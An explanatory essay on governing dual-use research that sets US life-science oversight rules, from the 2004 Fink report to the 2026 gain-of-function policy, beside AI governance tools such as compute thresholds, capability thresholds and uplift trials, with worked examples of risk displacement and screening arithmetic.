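# Governing general-purpose AI when misuse cannot be separated from benefit: the record of life-science oversight

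## What dual use means and how to tell reduced risk from displaced research

Knowledge, materials and tools are dual use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a virus spreads can help health officials prepare for a pandemic or help someone start one. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds faults in computer code can help engineers repair them or thieves exploit them. Biologists began to debate such work in the 1970s, when they first learned to recombine DNA. Universities and governments have since tried institutional review, funding pauses, redaction and central review of proposals. AI developers and governments now face similar decisions about general-purpose models. Before they borrow from the life-science record, they need a way to tell whether a rule lowered risk or sent the work somewhere else, which requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

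### Dual use and gain-of-function research

Export-control officials call an item dual-use when it has both civil and military applications. People who oversee research use the term for work that could bring both benefit and harm, whoever the user may be. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compare the two senses and apply the second to research. The confusion has carried over to AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability and took its own from a 2023 US executive order, which concerned models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

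Taken literally, the second sense covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife. Cooks need it, and it features in at least half of knife crimes, but nobody holds the manufacturer responsible. They narrow the sense by asking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The definition they call the most widely accepted comes from a 2004 study by the US National Research Council, known as the Fink report. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could divert directly against public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) grew out of that definition. It was the category in US policy from 2012 to 2026 for life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm.

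Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is ordinary laboratory biology. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe scientists altering genes to learn what those genes do, how a virus interacts with its host or how it evades the immune system, and note that virologists have used such methods for decades. The phrase has also come to mean riskier experiments that deliberately make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Wolinetz (2024), who had earlier run the science policy office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told a US Senate committee in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that virologists objected to that usage from the outset. One group cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop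 funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* describes the experiments that raise biosafety concerns as "an extremely small subset" of the field. The current US term, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, is meant to cover that subset. It comes from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars such work from federal funding and defines it by seven outcomes together with the prospect of significant societal harm.

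Six documents are central to the history of US dual-use oversight. The Fink report, formally *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, appeared in 2004. The government issued its Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern in 2012 and a companion policy for institutional oversight in 2014. Guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) followed in 2017, and a 2024 policy covered both dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy of 20 July 2026 replaced these four government documents.

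### General-purpose models, hosted access and open weights

A general-purpose model is an AI model that performs many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers train one by feeding very large datasets through a network of connected nodes. Each time the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. After training, the weights hold whatever the model has learned, but knowledge of virology or computer security is not stored in a separate part that a developer could remove.

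Oversight depends heavily on how people get access to a model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users type into an application or a website. Many providers also let other companies' software send requests to the model, and some let customers adjust it for their own needs without handing over the weights. The provider can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and correct a fault for everybody at once. A developer who publishes open weights gives up these controls. Anyone can download the weights, run them on a private machine and modify them, and the safeguards are easier to remove.

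Open weights let researchers and small firms study, test and adapt models they could never afford to build, since training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that no large developer would have built for them. A rule against open weights would therefore sacrifice some benefits even if it deterred everyone who intended misuse.

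### Why the harmful part does not come away

In 2005 scientists published a reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that, late in revision, the scientists added a statement that the work would inform measures against future pandemics. A few years later two laboratories, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, altered the H5N1 bird influenza virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals. The researchers were looking for the genetic signature of a virus that could cause a pandemic. Health officials who know the signature can watch for it in wild strains and plan vaccines accordingly. A malicious reader learns from the same result that such a virus is possible. Because both uses depend on that result, an editor who removes it to stop misuse also withholds it from health officials.

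Many scholars doubted the public-health case for the H5N1 work, and some scientists cited by Gillum and colleagues hold that safer substitutes could yield much of the same knowledge. Virologists answer that substitutes often lack the features being studied, such as how infectious a virus is or how long it persists. If a harmless organism can answer the research question, an overseer can ask researchers to use it, and the dilemma largely goes away. Otherwise, the overseer must weigh the beneficial use against the harmful one with poor information about both.

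With a model, legitimate use and misuse draw on the same skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A student and an attacker whose cultures have failed both need someone to spot the mistake. The standard test of this skill, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Even so, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a model's score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge. Deleting a list of dangerous facts would not remove the skill, because models show it on questions that contain none of those facts.

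Computer security presents the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that a developer may find it neither feasible nor profitable to remove a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, because security professionals use that ability to fix them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, consider a user who asks how best to break into a network. The user might be an attacker or someone responsible for defending the network, and the developer usually cannot tell which.

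The same paper describes a more specialised case from 2021. Two researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally steers away from toxic molecules and had it seek them instead. Within hours it generated more than 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents. Chemists want a model to recognise toxicity because they want safe drugs, so a model that couldn't recognise it would be worse at finding them.

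When harmful content cannot be separated from beneficial content, an overseer can still try to distinguish between users and purposes, for example by allowing a particular laboratory to do an experiment or a particular customer to ask a question. This requires someone to control users' access to the capability.

### An experiment and a model compared

The two fields share the dilemma and differ in almost everything an overseer can take hold of.

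| | Pathogen experiment | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the hazard beforehand? | Usually in outline: a proposal names the organism and the change sought | Often not: developers test after training, and users discover more |
| How many actors? | A limited number of laboratories with suitable staff and containment | Few developers of leading models, about a billion users; with open weights, anyone |
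| Who pays? | Often a government, which can attach conditions | Mostly private companies |
| Does the work need physical materials? | Yes: organisms, equipment and a laboratory | No, though biological or chemical harm still does |
| Can anyone reverse a release? | Staff can stop the work; nobody can unpublish the result | A provider can withdraw a hosted model; nobody can recall open weights |

Reviewers can foresee some misuses better than others. A virologist who proposes to change a pathogen's host range identifies the main concern for the reviewer. Experiments can still have unexpected results, so the 2026 policy requires scientists to stop at once, and to report within 24 hours, if federally funded work may have become the prohibited kind. A model's developer writes no such proposal, because training aims at general competence. Grinbaum and Adomaitis stress that language models can be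 misused in ways no current evaluation foresees, because the models can do so many things. They also argue that biology, like AI, deals with artefacts and not only with hazards found in nature, since the altered H5N1 strains did not exist until scientists made them.

Life-science oversight works mainly through government funding, so this form of control covers only the research that the government funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that previous US policies had not covered research without federal funding. In the 2026 policy, the government concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, would take further legislation. An AI developer spending its investors' money has no grant to lose, so a government that wants to influence it needs a statute, a purchasing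 contract, an export rule or the company's consent.

The need for physical materials makes oversight easier. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a design for a new toxin does damage only if someone can make and distribute the substance, and that controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on chemicals rather than on information about them. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* hold that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hinder novices. Much of any benefit from restricting models therefore depends on how well other people guard the materials. Cybersecurity has no equivalent barrier, because the attack is itself software.

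The ease of reversing a release differs more between downloadable and hosted models than between biology and AI. Copies of a published method persist, and so do copies of downloaded weights. Platforms that offer weights for download can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but determined users keep or re-share their own. Hosted access has no good parallel in the life sciences. The closest equivalent would be a laboratory that ran experiments for outsiders one at a time, read every request, and could stop at short notice.

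### Four results of a rule

When a government or company restricts dual-use work, risk falls if fewer hazardous projects go ahead, or if the same projects go ahead more safely, provided that nothing equally dangerous takes their place.

Displacement occurs when restricted work reappears in another country, under another funder, in another form or at a later date. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues gathered 45 biosafety officers, compliance professionals and researchers in Reno, Nevada, to discuss that year's US policy. They heard fears that research would move to less regulated places, inside the country and abroad, because the policy applied only to federally funded work. The workshop recorded participants' expectations, so it cannot show how often research actually moves. According to Wolinetz, displacement also weakens US influence over safety, because funding foreign collaborations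 and training foreign scientists gives the United States a way to insist on safety standards abroad, which it loses when the work proceeds without it.

A rule may also deter useful work, causing the loss of beneficial research it did not aim to stop. Infectious disease experts raised this objection to the 2026 policy in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), warning that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Wolinetz notes, for example, that once the COVID-19 virus was everywhere and countermeasures were few, confining research to laboratories at the highest containment level would have drastically cut the number of people who could work on vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. In such a case, losing research is itself dangerous, and an assessment that counts only laboratory hazards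 will miss that danger.

Finally, a rule may change nothing because it misses the hazardous work, leads to what Wolinetz calls "checkbox compliance", or forbids something nobody was going to do. An AI developer likewise changes nothing by refusing a question that any search engine answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term marginal risk for the amount by which a release raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Prohibiting a release with almost no marginal risk would achieve almost nothing. But judging each release this way can mislead, as the report also describes, because a long series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single decision permitted.

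Most rules prevent some misuse but also deter some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell propose two ratios for weighing these effects. Their Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use. Their Targetedness Ratio, as defined in their equation, divides the proportional reduction in misuse by the proportional reduction in legitimate use. (A sentence elsewhere in the paper inverts this second ratio.) The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per unit of benefit lost, so a restriction is worth having when the product exceeds 1.

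In a hypothetical case, if a model's misuse does 10 units of harm a year and its legitimate use does 100 units of good, its Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that halves misuse and reduces legitimate use by 2% has a Targetedness Ratio of 25. It prevents 5 units of harm and loses 2 units of good, and the product of the two ratios is 2.5. A less targeted filter that reduces legitimate use by 10% prevents the same 5 units of harm but loses 10 units of good, so users would be better off without it.

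### When displacement cancels the gain

Anderljung and Hazell's product assumes that blocked misuse stays blocked. To allow for displacement, let a rule stop N units of work, each carrying a risk q. A unit might be a laboratory-year, one project or a thousand requests to a model. The rule removes Nq of expected harm at the place where it applies. A share s of the stopped work then reappears elsewhere, at r times the original risk, which adds back sN × rq. The change in expected harm is

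−Nq + sNrq = −Nq(1 − sr).

Risk falls only if sr is below 1. If sr equals 1, the rule moves the risk elsewhere without reducing it, and if sr is above 1, the rule increases the risk.

All numbers in this example are invented. A country's laboratories perform 100 laboratory-years of a certain kind of research, with 0.002 expected accidents in each, or 0.20 in total. A new rule stops 50 of those laboratory-years, and the remaining 50 carry 0.10 expected accidents. But 30 of the stopped laboratory-years move to places where the risk is double, 0.004 each, which adds 0.12. Expected accidents rise from 0.20 to 0.22, although total research falls from 100 laboratory-years to 80. In the formula, N is 50, s is 0.6 and r is 2, so sr is 1.2 and the change is +0.02.

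Expected accidents would fall by half in the country that made the rule, and its officials could report that in good faith. But the rule would displace some research and raise total risk. It would also deter useful work, because 20 laboratory-years of research would be lost, along with whatever good they would have done. With r at 2, total expected accidents would stay the same if 25 laboratory-years reappeared elsewhere, and would fall to 0.18 if only 20 did.

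The value of r can be above or below 1. Work probably becomes more dangerous if it moves to a less experienced laboratory or out of the regulator's sight. It becomes less dangerous if it continues with a safer substitute organism, so the rule reduces risk even if all of the work continues in that form (s = 1). The same scheme covers postponement. If a pause delays everything by five years and the work then resumes exactly as before, sr equals 1 and the eventual total risk is unchanged. If vaccines or containment improve in those five years, r falls below 1 and the delay has reduced the risk.

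Averages can mislead here. Suppose the scientists who give up are cautious, with 0.001 accidents per laboratory-year, while the 30 laboratory-years that move belong to bolder groups. Those groups must then have had about 0.0027 accidents per laboratory-year for the average to stay at 0.002. Doubling their risk gives 0.16 expected accidents elsewhere, and the world total becomes 0.26 instead of 0.22. An evaluator should therefore measure s as a share of the risk, where possible, rather than of the projects.

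The same reasoning applies to the AI filter that prevented 5 units of harm at a loss of 2. If 70% of the blocked misuse moves to an open-weight model that helps just as much, the filter prevents only 1.5 units of harm, which is less than the 2 lost. Attackers can make this move because they can run open-weight models offline, where no provider can monitor them. The value of r falls less if the open model is less capable than the hosted one, but more because nobody is watching its user.

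### Measuring a rule when catastrophes are rare

Disasters can be too rare for an evaluator to judge a rule by counting them before and after it takes effect. In the invented example, if accidents occur independently, the chance of seeing none in the 100-laboratory-year period is 82% without the rule and 80% with it, so zero is the most likely count in both cases. Telling the two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) would require repeating that period about 8,000 times under each regime. An accident-free record is also weak evidence of safety, because 100 laboratory-years without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.03 accidents per laboratory-year, fifteen times the rate assumed above.

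Wolinetz told the Senate committee that there is very little evidence in the history of biomedical research of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory and causing an outbreak, but that the risk is not zero. Sceptics of regulation can read that record as proof that the danger is small, and defenders can read it as proof that the precautions work. Even a catastrophe may not settle the question, because people may disagree about its cause. Gillum and colleagues cite uncertainty over the origin of COVID-19 as one reason the gain-of-function debate became so polarised.

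Deliberate misuse is harder still to measure. It depends on the intentions of a few people who hide them, and a researcher who tried to find out directly how much a model helps with a weapon could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with other available resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Novices with access to language models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than novices without access, but few people in either group completed it, which limits what the comparison can show. Exploratory analyses suggested that the models helped people to start tasks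 and get further through them. Since even a harmless exercise with willing participants produced too few successes for a firm answer, counting real attacks will not provide one.

Computer-based tasks are easier to run, but studies that use them can still be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 10 participants without a scientific background, who worked on written and multiple-choice questions for two months, and 47 with a scientific background, most of whom completed a single programming task. Written tests of the model alone are less direct evidence of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the Virology Capabilities Test does not directly assess whether a model is willing to help with harm, whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory, or how much the model improves a person's performance.

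So an evaluation of a rule must rely on things that happen often enough to count, each of which estimates one part of the formula. The number of projects stopped estimates N. NIH announced in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that all work already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remains paused until the agency sets its own requirements, and one could list those projects. The list would not show how risky each project was, and it would omit proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal.

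Overseers can estimate s by tracing where the work went, but this is the figure they most often lack. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that support federally funded research with this potential must also report any such work with non-federal funding each year. These reports should reveal when work moves from one funder to another within the same university. They can miss work that moves to a foreign laboratory or to a private one with no federal money. Overseers need other evidence to find that work, such as publications, job changes and new facilities, and they need some knowledge of safety practices at the destination to judge r.

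Cost and delay are relevant to whether oversight deters useful work. The participants in Reno complained of unfunded administrative burdens, and staff hours are at least easy to record. Delay is harder to assess because its effect depends on the research being delayed. The 2026 policy sets a target of 90 days for outside review of a proposal, and a delay of that length is a loss if it holds up a vaccine study but may be a gain if it holds up a dangerous experiment.

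Whether it is a gain depends on the last proxy, time bought, which covers how long it takes someone else to produce the same result or release an equally capable model, and what defenders do in the meantime. For AI models, that time can be short. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Withholding a capability for that long may give defenders a few months to repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stock a vaccine, but the delay does little to reduce risk if nobody does any of this.

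## Defining which experiments and models need review

Someone has to decide that a rule applies to a piece of work before anyone can review, pause or refuse it. US officials and their advisers have written several definitions of risky life-science research since 2004, and governments and AI developers now write their own for models. A narrow definition leaves out dangerous work, while a wide one includes so much harmless work that reviewers struggle to find the few cases that matter.

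### Effects, agents and pandemic potential, 2004 to 2024

The Fink report named seven "experiments of concern" that it said experts should discuss before scientists began them. These would show how to make a vaccine ineffective; make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs; make a pathogen more virulent or a harmless microbe virulent; make a pathogen spread more easily; change the range of hosts it infects; help it evade diagnosis or detection; or make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon. The report defined the experiments by their effects and named no organisms, so work on any microbe could qualify.

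In 2007 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, revised the seven categories of experiments. It dropped the separate category for weapons and added one for making a host population more susceptible and another for creating a new pathogen or bringing back an extinct one. Most later US definitions borrow from this version.

The government's 2012 policy paired seven such effects with a list of 15 agents and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and highly pathogenic avian influenza. A project needed review only if it used a listed agent and scientists could reasonably anticipate one of the effects. It counted as dual-use research of concern only if reviewers then found that someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. The policy came out during the H5N1 dispute, and officials soon added further rules for "certain pathogens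 and toxins", as Yandell calls them in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The short list was easy to check, but it contained no coronavirus, so an experiment to make one more transmissible fell outside the policy in the years before COVID-19.

The 2017 P3CO guidance required funders to judge whether they could reasonably anticipate that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, rather than check the project against a list. Such a pathogen was one whose transmissibility or virulence had been increased, and which was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A fast-spreading but mild virus therefore did not qualify, nor did a disease of crops or cattle. The guidance also excluded pathogens circulating in nature, as well as surveillance and vaccine development.

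In 2024 the government combined the two approaches. Category 1 paired a much longer list of agents, including all select agents (those that only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold), with nine experimental effects. Category 2 covered work expected to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever the starting organism. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal, which many scientists had feared would complicate research on cold viruses and other low-risk pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of lax oversight, gave the rules an A minus and called them "a lot clearer and more specific" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

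The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject, and NIH told scientists in its *Implementation Update* that the order's definitions now took precedence. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time that several experts found those definitions vague and too broad. The policy of July 2026 nevertheless keeps much of the order's wording.

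### The test of July 2026

Dangerous gain-of-function research, as the U.S. Government now defines it, must satisfy two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the harmful consequences of a biological agent worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules);
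2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of an immunisation;
3. conferring resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping the agent evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of disseminating it;
5. altering the hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

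The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

The seven outcomes are close to the advisory board's 2007 categories. In 2012, similar outcomes were paired with a list of agents, which the government has since removed. "Biological agent" now means any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. A mould that rots stored grain would qualify. The government has also removed a qualification from the category on immunity. The 2007 version, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis reproduce, covered only disruption "without clinical and/or agricultural justification".

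Because the policy covers so many organisms and effects, its clause on consequences has to exclude nearly all ordinary microbiology. The policy defines these consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An "information hazard", or harm from knowledge rather than from an escaped organism, can also count. The policy sets no threshold for deaths, dollar losses or probability.

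The government uses probability to separate banned work from work that needs review. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome cannot receive federal money. Work that "could potentially" lead to one is potential DGOF research, which an independent review body must examine before an agency funds it. The policy explains "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, as judged by relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists must therefore judge whether the likelihood of a listed outcome from their own experiments is very low, non-trivial or substantial, without numerical thresholds. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between the two categories ambiguous. A footnote to the definition makes the line harder to draw because it calls for weighing the possible benefit to medical countermeasures against the negative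 consequences. Two scientists could agree on an experiment's hazards and still classify it differently because they disagree about its value.

### Reasons for the change, and objections to the wording

The Department of Health and Human Services said in a press release that the policy focuses on the consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". There is a good argument for dropping the list, since both natural and engineered hazards can be missing from it. A mirror organism, for example, would not be on any list of known pathogens. A list also lets a determined researcher avoid review by switching to an unlisted close relative.

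*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) also describes the change as a shift from a list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on consequences. That description of earlier policy is only partly right, because the 2017 guidance and Category 2 of the 2024 policy already judged research by what it would produce. They considered only human pandemics, which gave reviewers a much clearer idea of what to look for.

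Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules and wants strict controls, was far less happy with these. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying she thought its drafters meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. The policy explicitly protects vaccine and drug development, which counts against that reading of their motives.

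She also points out, in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Science report, that researchers run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. This objection is harder to answer than her first. She and Lipsitch both feared that uncertainty would discourage studies with almost no risk of causing disease. About half of the 40 NIH projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics.

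If the definition is vague, penalties will lead most scientists to report too much or choose another topic. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose existing federal grants and eligibility for new ones for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless project loses only some time.

Agencies could narrow the uncertainty with guidance. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised it within 120 days, a period that ended on 17 November. Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for it in a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November.

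### Why most computer work is exempt

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when used to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the White House has chosen to monitor AI in biology through an interagency group instead of banning its use in hazardous projects.

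The exemption spares reviewers from examining a great deal of drug discovery and vaccine modelling, and a design harms nobody until someone builds it. But the exemption fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy, which accepts that information can itself be hazardous. A university group with federal money may design an agent on a computer and publish the design, all of which is exempt, and a laboratory with no federal money may then build the agent outside the funding rule.

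### One experiment under five definitions

In a hypothetical example, scientists at a federally funded laboratory want to know why an influenza vaccine has become less effective. They put several mutations that have already appeared in patients into a weakened laboratory strain of seasonal influenza, then test whether antibodies from vaccinated people still recognise the virus.

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
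|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Discuss before starting | The result may show how to make a vaccine ineffective |
| 2012 policy | Outside | Seasonal influenza is not among the 15 agents |
| 2017 guidance | Outside | Nobody expects the weakened strain to spread widely and cause severe disease |
| 2024 policy | Outside both categories | The virus is not on the longer list and should not gain pandemic potential |
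| 2026 policy | Disputed | The work concerns a listed outcome, and its possible consequences are open to argument |

Under the 2026 wording, one committee could clear the project because the strain is weak, the mutations are already circulating, and the results would help to update the vaccine. Another could call it potential DGOF research because publishing which mutations defeat the vaccine might create an information hazard. A very strict reader could call it prohibited because the scientists are deliberately looking for mutations that disrupt immunisation. The work would be exempt if the same team only used a computer model to predict which mutations escape the vaccine.

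The older definitions work better in this example because they don't require review of a fairly safe experiment. The 2026 test would work better for an experiment to make an unlisted animal virus infect new species of livestock. The 2012 list would not cover that experiment, and neither would the 2017 guidance if the virus posed no threat to people.

### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous proposals are rare, so even an accurate screen flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose scientists submit 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are dangerous. A screen that catches 90% of the dangerous proposals finds 18 and misses 2. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980, it produces 499 false alarms. Reviewers receive 517 proposals, and about one in 29 is dangerous.

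Vague wording makes this worse. If nervous scientists and administrators double the false-alarm rate to 10%, the screen produces 998 false alarms and still finds the same 18 dangerous proposals, so only one flagged proposal in 56 is dangerous.

A list reduces false alarms because fewer proposals are screened. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 proposals use listed agents, including 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. With the original error rates, the screen now finds 13 or 14 dangerous proposals and raises about 24 false alarms, so more than a third of its referrals are justified. But it misses 6 or 7 dangerous proposals instead of 2. In this example, the broad test catches 4.5 more dangerous proposals on average and raises about 105 extra false alarms for each. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes an hour of a colleague's time and a missed case could start a pandemic. It is much harder to justify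 if each false alarm delays a useful study for months.

A second check helps if it draws on different information. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would reduce the 517 referrals to about 41. Of these, 16 would be dangerous, and the two checks together would have missed the other 4 of the original 20.

Definitions for AI usually apply to whole models, and few companies build leading ones, so a regulator can examine a dozen models that turn out to be harmless without being overburdened. It is harder to find a property that separates the models worth examining from the rest.

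### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance, and it tends to rise with a model's general ability. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

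President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. Developers above it had to report their training runs, safety tests and security measures to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because a specialised model can be relevant to biology at a much smaller size. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

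Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of training data, and then by six. Evo 2, a model of DNA described by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, learned from about nine trillion DNA letters, and its largest version has 40 billion weights. That gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

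Evo 2 would have exceeded the US threshold for biological models about twentyfold, but it is well below the European threshold, which is meant for general-purpose models. The computational exemption can also place a specialised biological design model outside the US life-science policy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

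A compute threshold has the same strengths and weaknesses as a list of agents. Anyone with the training records can apply it, but it measures the hazard only indirectly. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a model may improve after training if its user gives it tools or more time to reason.

### Capability thresholds and uplift

Several developers have adopted capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set its "high" biological threshold at meaningful help that would enable someone with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's comparable threshold concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) identifies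 three requirements common to most frameworks. The users must be non-experts, the help must make success reliable, and the model must give expert-level instruction that produces a material improvement.

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance on a task when they use a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can serve good or bad ends. In the simplest trial, researchers randomly assign similar people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task, and compare their results.

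A model's measured uplift depends heavily on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Gupta and colleagues compare it with a present-day internet search. The developer of Beam, an AI model released in November 2026, compared it with a rival model, Kimi K3. As public tools improve, a model's uplift will shrink against a current baseline but stay the same against one fixed in 2021. A comparison with only the latest rival measures marginal risk, so small increases can add up unnoticed.

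### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 found

The best evidence from physical laboratory work is still the large trial with novices that Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, the trial was meant to test whether models could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with some safeguards switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

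*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a typical improvement of 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

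In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The uplift from mid-2025 models was probably well below fivefold. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about those now on sale.

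On computer-based tasks the effect was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The design was weaker than Active Site's because only the 47 participants with a scientific background received their condition at random, while the other 10 alternated between working with and without models. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

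Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested planning on a larger scale. They divided 527 non-experts into three groups: one had a model from the start, another never had one, and a third wrote a plan without a model and then revised it with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were written with a model's help. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. In biology, with 139 participants, they found no material uplift, although experts rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level or better. This strict rule produces few false positives but can miss a modest effect or one that appears in only one of the two comparisons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions of success.

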